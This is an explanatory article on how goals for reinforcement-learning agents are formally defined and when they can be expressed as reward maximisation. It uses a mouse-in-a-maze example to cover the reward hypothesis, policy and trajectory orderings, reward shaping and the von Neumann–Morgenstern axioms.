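# Formal definitions of goals for learning agents and their relation to reward maximisation

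## What a goal and a reward are for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error which actions turn out well. The learning algorithm needs an exact measure of "well", usually a number called the reward, which the system receives after every action. The system's goal is then to collect as much reward as it can over time. People ordinarily mean something richer by a goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as representations that combine with knowledge of the world to organise purposeful behaviour. It isn't obvious that every such goal can be expressed as maximising reward, and formal work on goals tries to find out when it can.

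### A mouse in a maze

Most of the vocabulary comes from the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018), particularly its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. As an example, a mouse at the start of a small maze can turn left into a dead end or right into a corridor, and from the corridor it can step forward into a chamber with a piece of cheese. The mouse is the agent, which learns and makes decisions, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step, the agent is in some state (here, the mouse's location) and takes an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses, giving the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy could have the mouse always turn right at the start and always go forward in the corridor, or it could have the mouse toss a coin at the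 start to choose a direction.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of this loop in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how the state is described. Suppose the door to the cheese opens only if the mouse stepped on a plate at the start. The description "in the corridor" then leaves out something that affects what happens next, which is whether the mouse pressed the plate. The description "in the corridor, plate pressed" includes it.

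Animals and robots rarely see the full state. They get observations, such as a smell or a patch of wall, and can rely only on their history, which is the sequence of observations and actions so far. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses this more general setting, where a policy chooses each action based on the whole history. A sequence of states and actions is usually called a trajectory.

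Sutton and Barto count anything that the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. For a mouse, this includes its muscles, its sense organs and the machinery that computes its reward, even when that machinery is inside its head. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) explain that rewards have to be outside the agent's complete control because it could otherwise give itself the maximum forever, which would make the framework meaningless. They also concede that the universe contains no rewards as such, and that a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world. In their view, the most accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent, but they treat this system as part of the environment for convenience. Somebody or something (a designer, or evolution) therefore has to settle what is rewarded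 before there is anything to maximise.

### Reward, return and value

Write $R_t$ for the reward at step $t$. A single reward says little about how a run is going, since the mouse gets nothing for entering the corridor and yet has to enter it. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of all the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

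The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$, so a reward $k$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^{k-1}$ of its face value. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$ is the return it earns on average from there:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

Suppose the cheese is worth 1, every other reward is 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A mouse that turns right and then goes forward gets nothing on the first step and the cheese on the second, which ends the run. Its return is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Nothing here is random, so 0.9 is also the value of its policy from the start. The value from the corridor is 1. If the mouse instead chooses its first turn by coin toss and cannot leave the dead end, the value from the start falls to $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.45$.

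The discount factor changes what the agent should do. If the dead end, one step from the start, holds a crumb worth 0.5, then taking the crumb has value 0.5 and going for the cheese has value $\gamma$. A mouse with $\gamma = 0.9$ should therefore go for the cheese, and a mouse with $\gamma = 0.4$ should eat the crumb. Neither mouse is mistaken, because they have different goals, even though both get the same reward for the crumb and the same reward for the cheese.

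Legg and Hutter similarly illustrate that we can't say which of two agents is better at getting reward without specifying how much delay matters. In their example, a game gives 1 point for one action and 0 for the other. Agent A always chooses at random. Agent B picks the losing action for 100 rounds, then the winning one until round 5,000, and plays at random after that. After 100 rounds, A has an expected 50 points and B has none. Their expected scores are equal at round 200, and by round 5,000 B has 4,900 points to A's expected 2,500. In the very long run, both average half a point per round.

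Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), a reward can fail to capture part of a goal. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a robot receives a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, and it never gets better at escaping. Its return is 1 whether it escapes in two steps or two thousand, so the reward doesn't favour faster escapes. A common fix is to give a reward of −1 per step until the robot escapes, which makes the two returns −2 and −2,000.

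A single reward number also has no meaning by itself. Abel and Ho argue that a reward of 7 means nothing until the rewards add up to values and the values rank ways of behaving. Doubling every reward in the maze doubles every value and leaves the ranking unchanged. Adding 1 to every step's reward can change the ranking, because the run ends when the mouse eats. The direct route now returns $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$, while a mouse that paces the corridor forever, if the maze allows it, collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. The best policy is then never to eat the cheese, even though eating it still gives a larger reward than any other step.

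### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of one number that the agent receives over time. *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha's report on a conference session with Sutton, dates the hypothesis to 2004, and Bowling and colleagues also credit Sutton's statement of that year. Sutton and Barto's textbook states it in nearly the same words.

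The claim implies that the reward is a single number, so cheese and safety from the cat must be measured on one scale. It also implies that rewards are added together and that the agent cares about the expected total. A mouse that prefers half a piece of cheese for certain to an even chance of a whole one therefore needs a reward that is not proportional to the amount of cheese, such as 0.6 for the half and 1 for the whole.

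Sutton and Barto support the hypothesis mainly by example. Researchers have rewarded a walking robot in proportion to its forward motion; a can-collecting robot might get 1 per can, and a chess program 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. These cases show that a great many goals fit the hypothesis, but not that all do. Sutton and Barto seem to recognise this. In their teaching slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, they ask whether a single reward number is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) are more concerned about the hypothesis's influence. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, they list it among three assumptions that shape much of what researchers take the field to be.

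Sutton's wording of the hypothesis is too loose to prove or refute, since it is only that goals can be "well thought of" as reward maximisation. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference between histories (or between gambles over histories). They interpret the hypothesis as the claim that, for any such preference, there is a reward and a discount that rank policies just as the preference does. Such a reward and discount exist if and only if the preference meets certain exact conditions.

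This claim is easy to confuse with a later one that has a similar name. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their example is a squirrel whose only goal is to minimise hunger. In a real wood, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the places and bluff other squirrels about them. On this account, one simple reward gives rise to perception, planning, memory and social intelligence because the world is complicated. They cite AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a signal of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and developed new opening sequences in the process.

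"Reward is enough" makes a claim about where abilities come from, while the reward hypothesis is about what rewards can express. Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing the two, and either could be true without the other. Hunger might be enough to make a squirrel clever even if some goals have no reward that captures them. It is also possible that every goal has such a reward, but that maximising a simple one in a rich world yields far less than Silver and colleagues hope. The two claims are often mentioned together, perhaps because Sutton helped put forward both. Bowling and colleagues connect them through the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. If that definition is right and every goal is a reward to maximise, they point out, then solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building artificial intelligence.

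Most objections to the 2021 paper concern its claim about intelligence. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis so vague as to be almost meaningless and says its proponents repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The complaint is partly fair, because the squirrel example is only an illustration and the AlphaZero evidence, though specific, comes from a board game. Neither the complaint nor these examples address whether a given goal has a reward that expresses it.

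### Two things that "goal" can mean

So far "goal" has mostly meant what the agent maximises. Researchers also use the word to mean a particular outcome the agent tries to reach, often in the same book. In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) find both uses in Sutton and Barto, where the goal is sometimes to maximise return and sometimes to grasp a spoon or get to the refrigerator.

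The spoon and the refrigerator are target states, which the agent acts to bring about. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) defines a goal in this sense as a set of world states, all equivalent for the purpose, that an agent wants to reach through its own action. A goal is a set of states because most details of the world are irrelevant to it. If the mouse's target is to have eaten the cheese, the set includes states in which it has done so, whichever way it is facing. A target state can be written down without numbers. Return is a success metric, a quantity that scores how well the agent has done, and such a metric can apply even to an agent that isn't trying to bring about anything.

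Some definitions make the reward part of the goal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, defines a goal as a pair $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. For the mouse, $z_g$ might be "at the cheese", and $R_g$ might equal 1 there and 0 elsewhere. An ordinary reinforcement learner receives only the second part, as rewards, and its training determines which target states it ends up heading for.

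This is why the sentence "the mouse's goal is reward" is ambiguous. If "goal" means the success metric, the sentence is true of every mouse in the maze, because the maze is set up to score mice by reward. That includes a mouse that tosses a coin at the start and has learned nothing, which scores 0.45. Legg and Hutter use this sense when they say that an agent's goal is, narrowly speaking, always fixed, whatever tricks or puzzles it must master to get its rewards.

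If "goal" means a target state, the sentence is a claim about what the mouse is after, and it may well be false. Four mice could all turn right and go forward for different reasons. One is after the cheese, one heads for the chamber whether or not it contains cheese, one follows a smell, and one is after the reward signal itself and would take any route to it. All four score 0.9. Their scores will differ only once somebody moves the cheese, changes the smell or finds a way to trigger the signal without food. We therefore need experiments to find out whether a trained agent aims at reward or whether reward only caused its current habits, because we can't determine this from the definition of its task.

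Bowling and colleagues distinguish between an agent that has its own preferences and one that is meant to act on a designer's preferences. In the second case, the designer tries to express a goal as a numerical reward and may fail. For example, Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when this loses the game.

Saying what goal a learning system has raises three questions. The first is whether the goal can be stated as a reward. "Eat the cheese" was easy, but "eat the cheese only on days when you have already been to the water" depends on the past, so a reward based only on the mouse's current position can't capture it. The second is whether the system pursues a goal. People disagree, for example, about whether a thermostat is trying to keep a room at 20 degrees. In a 2016 post recorded in Matuschak's notes on *Rich Sutton*,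 Sutton draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that having a goal depends partly on the observer, and that a system has one when treating it that way is a useful means of understanding what it does. The third is whether the goal the system pursues is the one the reward described. A perfect score in training doesn't settle this, since the mouse that heads for an empty chamber had one.

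## Choosing what the goal is defined over

We can check whether a reward expresses a goal only if the goal is also defined in some other form. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward he receives. Alice must decide what the task is and what signal will convey it to Bob. If she specifies the task by writing down a reward, she makes both decisions at once and can no longer ask whether it was the right reward. Abel and colleagues therefore suggest using reward only to convey the task. They count a reward as expressing a task when the values it produces satisfy the task's constraints. They consider only Markov rewards, which depend on the latest state, action or transition and not on earlier history.

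A person setting a goal for an agent could start from almost anything. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) mention an instruction in words ("balance this pole") and an imagined state of affairs, such as any winning position in chess. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) report that researchers represent goals as states, observations, lists of features, encoded sentences and target returns. They consider these representations useful but imprecise, because it often isn't clear which reward corresponds to them. The exact definitions of a goal range from a single state to a ranking of gambles whose outcomes are whole histories.

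### Goal states and optimal policies

The simplest definition names a goal state $g$, with a reward for reaching it:

$$R(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' = g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the mouse, $g$ is the chamber with the cheese. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that "the goal is a state" can mean either finishing there or passing through it. A mouse that visits the chamber and then runs back to its nest succeeds only on the second reading. Discounting the reward also adds a preference for speed that wasn't in the goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, reaching the chamber in two steps has a return of 0.9 and reaching it in four has a return of 0.729, so the mouse should hurry even if Alice doesn't care when it arrives.

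Abel and colleagues raise a more serious objection, using a textbook four-by-three grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the task is just to reach the goal quickly, walking into the fire and standing still forever are equally failures, though most designers would want to distinguish them. The same problem arises in the maze if we put a trap in the dead end. A mouse that waits in the corridor and a mouse that walks into the trap both miss the cheese, so the goal-state reward gives each of them 0.

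Alice could instead name an optimal policy $\pi^*$, such as "right at the start, forward in the corridor". This specifies the route as well as the destination, but still doesn't rank the failures.

Policies are also awkward to combine. Abel and Ho describe a rat that wants a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big cheese and a small pink one in another. The best path for each goal bends towards that goal's small cheese. Averaging the two paths could send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. To get all three, the rat has to combine the goals first and then work out a new path.

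### Why "it maximises some reward" excludes almost nothing

It is tempting to say that a system has a goal if its behaviour maximises some reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a construction that makes this definition nearly empty. Take any policy $\pi$ that always picks the same action in the same state, and penalise every departure from it:

$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

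No return can exceed 0, and $\pi$ earns 0 because it never takes a penalised action, so it is optimal whatever it does. Suppose a mouse turns left and sits in the dead end until it starves, and would wait if placed in the corridor. Under the reward built from its policy, its return is 0, while going for the cheese returns $-1 - 0.9 = -1.9$.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* repeats the old observation that any behaviour maximises some utility function, even that of a creature that just twitches, but argues against drawing too much from it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the reverse case, a goal that fits every behaviour, using a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy gets the mouse the same amount of cheese, so every strategy is optimal. Without some further condition, a definition based on optimal behaviour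 would count the mouse as directed towards cheese, and towards anything else it cannot influence.

A reward of 0 everywhere makes even random behaviour optimal. The definition excludes a little more if it requires the policy to be the only optimal one. For example, Skalse and Abate note that no Markov reward makes it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

We copied the 0-and-−1 reward from the behaviour, so it implies only that the mouse will carry on as before. By contrast, saying that the mouse maximises the cheese it eats implies that a competent mouse will change its route when somebody moves the cheese. To say something substantial about a system, we have to either fix the reward independently of what the system does or require it to match more of the ranking than the top.

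### Acceptable policies and policy orderings

A set of acceptable policies is any non-empty subset $\Pi_G$ of the deterministic policies, which pick one definite action in each state. Abel and colleagues consider two standards for expressing such a set. On the stricter one, all acceptable policies must tie for the highest value from the start state $s_0$. On the looser one, which they call the range version, acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable policy:

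$$v_{\pi_g}(s_0) > v_{\pi_b}(s_0) \quad \text{for all } \pi_g \in \Pi_G,\ \pi_b \notin \Pi_G$$

The choice of standard matters, as an adaptation of one of their examples shows. A mouse passes through two rooms, and in each it can keep to the wall or dash across the open floor. Alice accepts one dash but not two. For the acceptable policies to tie, the reward must be the same for the wall and the dash in each room, so two dashes score as well as none. The range version only requires every acceptable policy to score higher than every unacceptable one, and a reward of −1 per dash achieves this. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the acceptable policies have values 0, −0.9 and −1, and the unacceptable one has −1.9. However, this reward also gives the mouse a reason to avoid the one dash that Alice allows.

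A policy ordering can express more detail than an acceptable set. It is a partial order on the deterministic policies, so Alice can mark some as excellent, some as tolerable and some as terrible. If she ranks $\pi_1$ above $\pi_2$, the reward must give $\pi_1$ a higher value, and if she declares them equal, it must give them equal values. The reward may order unranked pairs either way. An acceptable set under the stricter standard is the special case of a policy ordering with two grades.

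Skalse and Abate define a task as an ordering of all policies, because learners rarely find the optimum in a complex environment. A robot's training will typically end with a decent but imperfect policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies correctly too. The maze with the trap shows the danger of a reward that ranks them wrongly. The table gives the value of three policies in this maze under three rewards, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a run that ends at the cheese or the trap.

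| Policy | 1 for cheese | 1 for cheese, −1 for trap | 0 for "right, then forward", −1 for any other action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the cheese | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wait in the corridor forever | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| Walk into the trap | 0 | −1 | −1 |

All three rewards have the same optimal policy, so a mouse that learns perfectly would behave the same way under each. But under the reward copied from the desired policy, the waiting mouse gets −1 for every step after the first, for a total of −9, while the trapped mouse gets −1 only once. If training reached only these two bad policies, it would favour the trap.

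### Trajectories and histories

Alice may care about what happens more than about the rule that produced it. A trajectory ordering is a partial order on sequences of $N$ state–action pairs,

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_{N-1}, a_{N-1}),$$

and a reward expresses it if the discounted returns over those $N$ steps come out in the same order. This suits goals that depend on timing or manner. Abel and colleagues give the example of reaching a goal safely in under thirty steps, or else just getting to a subgoal in under twenty. For the mouse, cheese with dry feet might rank above cheese with wet feet, and both above a drink of water.

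A trajectory ordering doesn't determine how to compare gambles. Suppose the corridor leads to the cheese half the time and to the cat half the time, and the dead end holds a crumb instead of a trap. Alice ranks cheese above crumb and crumb above cat. Rewards of 1, 0.3 and 0 match her ranking, and so do rewards of 1, 0.3 and −1. With the first set, turning right is worth $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, which beats the crumb. With the second, it is worth 0, so the mouse should take the crumb. Bob therefore can't work out which way to turn from Alice's ranking, even though it covers every outcome.

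Bowling and colleagues avoid this by defining preferences over gambles as well. Their preference relation ranks probability distributions over finite histories, and $A \succsim B$ means that distribution $A$ is at least as good as $B$. Alice can now compare "cheese or cat, with even odds" directly with "a crumb for certain". The definition also works for a mouse that can smell the cheese but can't see where it is.

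This kind of preference does not refer to the environment. Alice can prefer histories with cheese in them before she has seen the maze. If somebody then builds the maze as a mirror image, "right, then forward" no longer reaches the cheese, but her preference still applies. Bowling and colleagues think that defining a goal as a policy leaves too little need for intelligence. The agent then only has to carry out or restate the policy, and does not have to find out how to get the cheese.

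The environment comes back in when we compare policies. Together with a policy $\pi$, it gives a distribution $D_n^{\pi}$ over histories of length $n$. Bowling and colleagues prefer one policy to another if its histories are eventually always at least as good:

$$\pi_1 \succsim \pi_2 \iff \text{there is an } N \text{ such that } D_n^{\pi_1} \succsim D_n^{\pi_2} \text{ for all } n \ge N$$

This rule can separate Legg and Hutter's agents A and B, even though their long-run averages are equal. If we prefer more expected points, B is at least as good as A from round 200 onwards and never loses its lead, so the rule prefers B. The rule can also fail to rank two policies, for instance if they keep overtaking each other forever. Bowling and colleagues describe it as only one simple way to deal with endless runs.

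### Whose observations the goal is about

A preference over histories has to be defined over someone's observations. Bowling and colleagues call a goal subjective if it ranks histories of the agent's own observations and actions. The agent could, in principle, compute the reward from what it observes. An objective goal ranks histories of the designer's observations. The designer may observe more than the agent does, and has to send the reward as an additional signal.

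Suppose the experimenter sometimes swaps the cheese for a plastic copy that smells and tastes the same to the mouse. An overhead camera records which one is in the chamber. "Eat real cheese" is then an objective goal. The mouse's history is the same in both cases, so no ranking of its histories can place one above the other. The experimenter can still reward the mouse only for real cheese, and the reward then gives the mouse information it couldn't get elsewhere. In this setting, Bowling and colleagues have the designer apply the discount in advance. With $\gamma = 0.9$, cheese on the second step arrives as a reward of 0.9, and the mouse only has to add up its rewards.

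Pignatelli and colleagues describe the same distinction in terms of who holds the preference. They link subjective goals to intrinsic motivation, where the agent sets its own aims, and objective goals to an outside designer. The two descriptions usually agree, but not always. Alice might want a clean floor, which Bob can observe perfectly well. The preference is hers, but Bob could compute the reward himself. Whether an agent has enough information to pursue a goal unaided depends more on what it observes than on who wanted the goal.

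### When two rewards state the same goal

Different rewards might express the same task if a task is separate from its reward. Abel and Ho explain this with the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. They propose that rewards are the syntax of a goal. Rewards combine over time and over possible outcomes into values, much as words combine into sentences, and the goal's semantics is the preference over policies that these values represent.

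One way to change the form without changing the meaning is potential-based shaping. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) gives the formula, in which $\Phi$ assigns a number, called a potential, to each state:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose Alice encourages the mouse on its way to the cheese by giving the corridor a potential of 0.5 and every other state 0. Entering the corridor now gives a reward of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, and eating the cheese gives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The return is $0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, the same as before. The potentials of later states cancel out, leaving only the potential of the start state. No policy can affect the start state, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

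The subtraction is essential. If Alice only gives a reward of 0.45 for entering the corridor and the mouse can walk back to the start, going for the cheese returns $0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35$. Shuttling in and out of the corridor forever returns $0.45 + 0.9^2 \times 0.45 + \dots \approx 2.37$, so the mouse does best by never eating the cheese. With shaping, each step back gives a reward of $-0.5$, and shuttling forever returns 0. Abel and Ho make the same point about a marathon runner who rewards herself for beating the previous day's time. Unless she also penalises herself for getting slower, her best plan is to slow down and improve repeatedly.

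Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two Markov rewards rank all policies alike in a given environment with a given discount if and only if we can turn one into the other by some combination of shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its expected reward. For example, if stepping forward finds cheese half the time and an empty chamber half the time, a reward of 1 for the cheese is equivalent to a reward of 0.5 for either result. This equivalence can fail if the odds change, whereas shaping and rescaling don't depend on the odds.

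Whether two rewards express the same goal depends on whether we define a goal as the best behaviour or as a ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate show that if two rewards rank policies identically, they have the same optimal policies, but two rewards with the same optimal policies can rank other policies differently. For example, the three rewards for the maze with the trap express one goal under the first definition and three under the second. Abel and Ho define meaning as a ranking of policies but describe shaping as preserving optimal behaviour. Their example still holds because shaping preserves both, but for other changes to a reward we would have to choose a definition.

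### What speaks for each choice

Goal states are by far the easiest to write down. In a maze with ten squares and four actions, Alice only has to pick one square. The same maze has $4^{10}$ deterministic policies, about a million, and a full ranking would have to cover some 550 billion pairs. That is too many to write out by hand, so in practice a policy ordering has to come from a rule, such as "cheese first, then safety". A goal state is good enough when all failures are equally bad, or when the learner is almost certain to succeed.

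Naming an optimal policy makes sense only if Alice already knows what Bob should do in every situation, in which case she could simply program him to do it. A set of acceptable policies is better suited to permissions and prohibitions, because Alice can approve several ways of behaving without choosing between them. If training is likely to stop short of the optimum, there is a strong case for ordering all the policies, for the reason Skalse and Abate give.

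Trajectory orderings are practical because people can supply them. Someone who could never rank policies can watch two recorded runs and say which was better, and preference-based reinforcement learning uses such comparisons. Preferences over distributions of histories are harder for Alice to give, since she must also judge gambles. These preferences are the best choice when luck matters, when the agent sees only part of the world, or when Alice doesn't yet know the environment.

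There is also a case for starting from the reward, and Abel and Ho do not rule it out. Markov rewards work well with dynamic programming, a family of methods that compute the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Someone who starts from preferences has to ask how long the preferences take to describe and how hard they are to compute with, questions that Abel and Ho think researchers have rather neglected. Preferences can also express more than Markov rewards can, since only preferences that satisfy certain axioms have a matching reward.

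## Testing a goal against the axioms behind reward

The axioms come from economics. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli independently proposed in the eighteenth century that people maximise the expected value of a personal "utility" rather than money. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences over gambles can be described as maximising expected utility. Bowling and colleagues apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms to gambles over histories and add a fifth about time. Alice can check her goal against all five before trying to write a reward for Bob.

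### The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be gambles over histories, including gambles that give one history with certainty. The gamble $pA + (1-p)C$ gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. The notation $A \succ B$ means that Alice strictly prefers $A$ to $B$, and $A \sim B$ means that she finds them equally good.

Completeness requires that for any $A$ and $B$, $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both. "Get as much cheese as possible" satisfies it when nothing is random, since Alice can compare any two runs by weight of cheese. Suppose she wants the mouse to be well fed and well exercised, but has no view on how much running makes up for a missed meal. A long run without cheese and a short run with cheese are then unranked, which is different from being equally good. If Alice found them equally good, a slightly larger piece of cheese would make her prefer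 the short run, but when they are unranked she may still be unable to choose.

Transitivity requires that if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. Ranking cheeses by weight satisfies it. But suppose Alice prefers the heavier of two cheeses if their weights differ by at least 2 grams, and otherwise the one that smells better. Three pieces weigh 10, 11 and 12 grams, and the lighter a piece is, the better it smells. She prefers the 10-gram piece to the 11-gram piece, the 11 to the 12, and the 12 to the 10. No reward matches these preferences, because the 10-gram piece would need a higher value than the 12-gram piece and also a lower one.

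Independence requires that mixing the same third option into two gambles leaves their order unchanged:

$$A \succsim B \iff pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C \quad \text{for all } p \in (0,1)$$

The goal of getting the most cheese on average satisfies independence, but a goal that gives extra weight to certainty violates it. Suppose Alice prefers half a cheese for certain to an 80% chance of a whole one, but prefers a 20% chance of a whole one to a 25% chance of half. The second choice is the first with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into both options. If nothing has utility 0, her first choice requires $u(\text{half}) > 0.8\,u(\text{whole})$, and her second requires the opposite. An agent can dislike risk without violating independence. The mouse that valued half a cheese at 0.6 and a whole one at 1 was cautious, but it would choose the whole-cheese gamble in both cases.

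Continuity requires that if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, some probability $p$ makes $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$. A mouse that will risk meeting the cat for cheese if the risk is small enough satisfies this axiom, because at some level of risk it is indifferent between going and staying at home. The goal "never take any risk of meeting the cat" violates it. The trip is better than staying at home if there is no chance of meeting the cat and worse if there is any chance, so no level of risk makes the mouse indifferent. A large penalty only approximates this goal. With rewards of 1 for cheese, −999 for the cat and 0 for staying at home, the mouse should go whenever the chance of meeting the cat is below 1 in 1,000. Hard constraints and some limits on risk violate independence or continuity in similar ways.

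### A reward that depends on the whole history

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that a preference satisfies these four axioms if and only if some utility function $u$ represents it. This means that $A \succsim B$ exactly when $u(A) \ge u(B)$, and that the utility of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes:

$$u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\, u(h_i)$$

Continuity lets us assign numerical utilities to histories. We give the worst history in some set a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The utility of any other history in the set is the probability p at which Alice would be indifferent between that history and a gamble that yields the best history with probability p and the worst otherwise. Independence guarantees that the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible histories, weighted by their probabilities. Multiplying all the utilities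 by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the preference they represent.

Utility scores whole histories, while reward arrives step by step. Bowling and colleagues point out that we can get from one to the other by rewarding each change in utility. Let a transition $t$ be one observation and the agent's response to it, such as "at the cheese, eat", and let $h \cdot t$ be the history $h$ with $t$ added at the end. The reward is

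$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

The goal of eating the cheese only after visiting the water can be expressed by giving a history utility 0 until the mouse eats, then 1 if it visited the water first and −1 if it didn't. If the reward at each step is the change in utility, eating earns 1 after a visit to the water and −1 otherwise. The rewards over a run add up to $u(h) - u(\varepsilon)$, where $h$ is the history of the run and $\varepsilon$ is the empty history, because the intermediate utilities cancel. The policy with the highest expected total reward is therefore the one with the highest expected utility. The four axioms are enough to make the reward hypothesis true if reward may depend on the whole history.

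This result is too trivial to be of much use, because the reward only divides each history's utility among its steps. Somebody must already have scored every history before the reward can be known. A maze with ten squares and four actions has 40 transitions, so a Markov reward for it is a list of 40 numbers, but there are up to $40^{10}$ histories of ten steps, or about ten quadrillion. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent can't in general compute a history-based reward from its latest observation, and that the computation may be beyond any agent or observer with limited memory. The mouse would also learn little from experience, since the reward for eating after one history need not be the same after another.

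### Temporal γ-indifference

A Markov reward can exist only if the preference treats time consistently. The notation $t \cdot A$ means the gamble $A$ with the transition $t$ added at the beginning. If Alice discounts by 0.9 per step, making the mouse walk one step before either the cheese or the crumb should multiply the difference in their value by 0.9. This is hard to state as an axiom about preferences, because preferences rank options but don't directly measure the gaps between them.

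Gambles solve this problem. Suppose Alice prefers $A$ to $B$ by $\alpha$ times as much as she prefers $C$ to $D$. In utilities,

$$u(A) - u(B) = \alpha\,[u(C) - u(D)]$$

Move the negative terms to the other side and divide by $1+\alpha$, so that the weights on each side add up to 1:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}u(A) + \tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}u(D) = \tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}u(B) + \tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}u(C)$$

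Each side is now the utility of a gamble, so the equation amounts to indifference between two gambles, which we can state without any utilities. To express discounting, we compare the gap between $t \cdot A$ and $t \cdot B$ with the gap between $A$ and $B$, and write $\gamma(t)$ for the factor. The weights are then $w = 1/(1+\gamma(t))$ and $1-w$, and the result is the axiom that Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference:

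$$w\,(t \cdot A) + (1-w)\,B \;\sim\; w\,(t \cdot B) + (1-w)\,A$$

Each transition $t$ must have a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 that makes this true for all $A$ and $B$. Walking may have a different discount from eating, but the discount for walking can't depend on what comes next.

The axiom is easiest to understand when $\gamma(t) = 1$ and all the weights are one half. Alice then faces two histories with equal probability and must put an extra step before one of them. The axiom requires her not to mind which one she delays, even if she much prefers one to the other. With a discount below 1, she would rather delay the worse history, and the unequal weights compensate for this.

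For a check with numbers, let $t$ be one step of walking, which earns 0 and has a discount of 0.9. Let $A$ be eating the cheese at once, worth 1, and $B$ the empty history, worth 0. Walking and then eating is worth 0.9, and walking to no purpose is worth 0. The two sides of the axiom are

$$\tfrac{1}{1.9}\times 0.9 + \tfrac{0.9}{1.9}\times 0 = 0.474 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{1.9}\times 0 + \tfrac{0.9}{1.9}\times 1 = 0.474$$

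The first gamble gives the cheese one step late 52.6% of the time, and the second gives it immediately 47.4% of the time. Alice is indifferent between them, as the axiom requires. With a discount of 0.5 in the weights, the gambles would be worth 0.6 and 0.333 to her and she would not be indifferent, so her preferences determine the discount.

The goal of drinking before eating fails the test. Cheese is worth −1 without a drink and 1 after one, while getting nothing is worth 0 in both cases. Adding the drink changes the gap between cheese and nothing from −1 to 1, so the drink's discount would have to be −1. Bowling and colleagues explain a well-known two-state counterexample as a violation of the same axiom.

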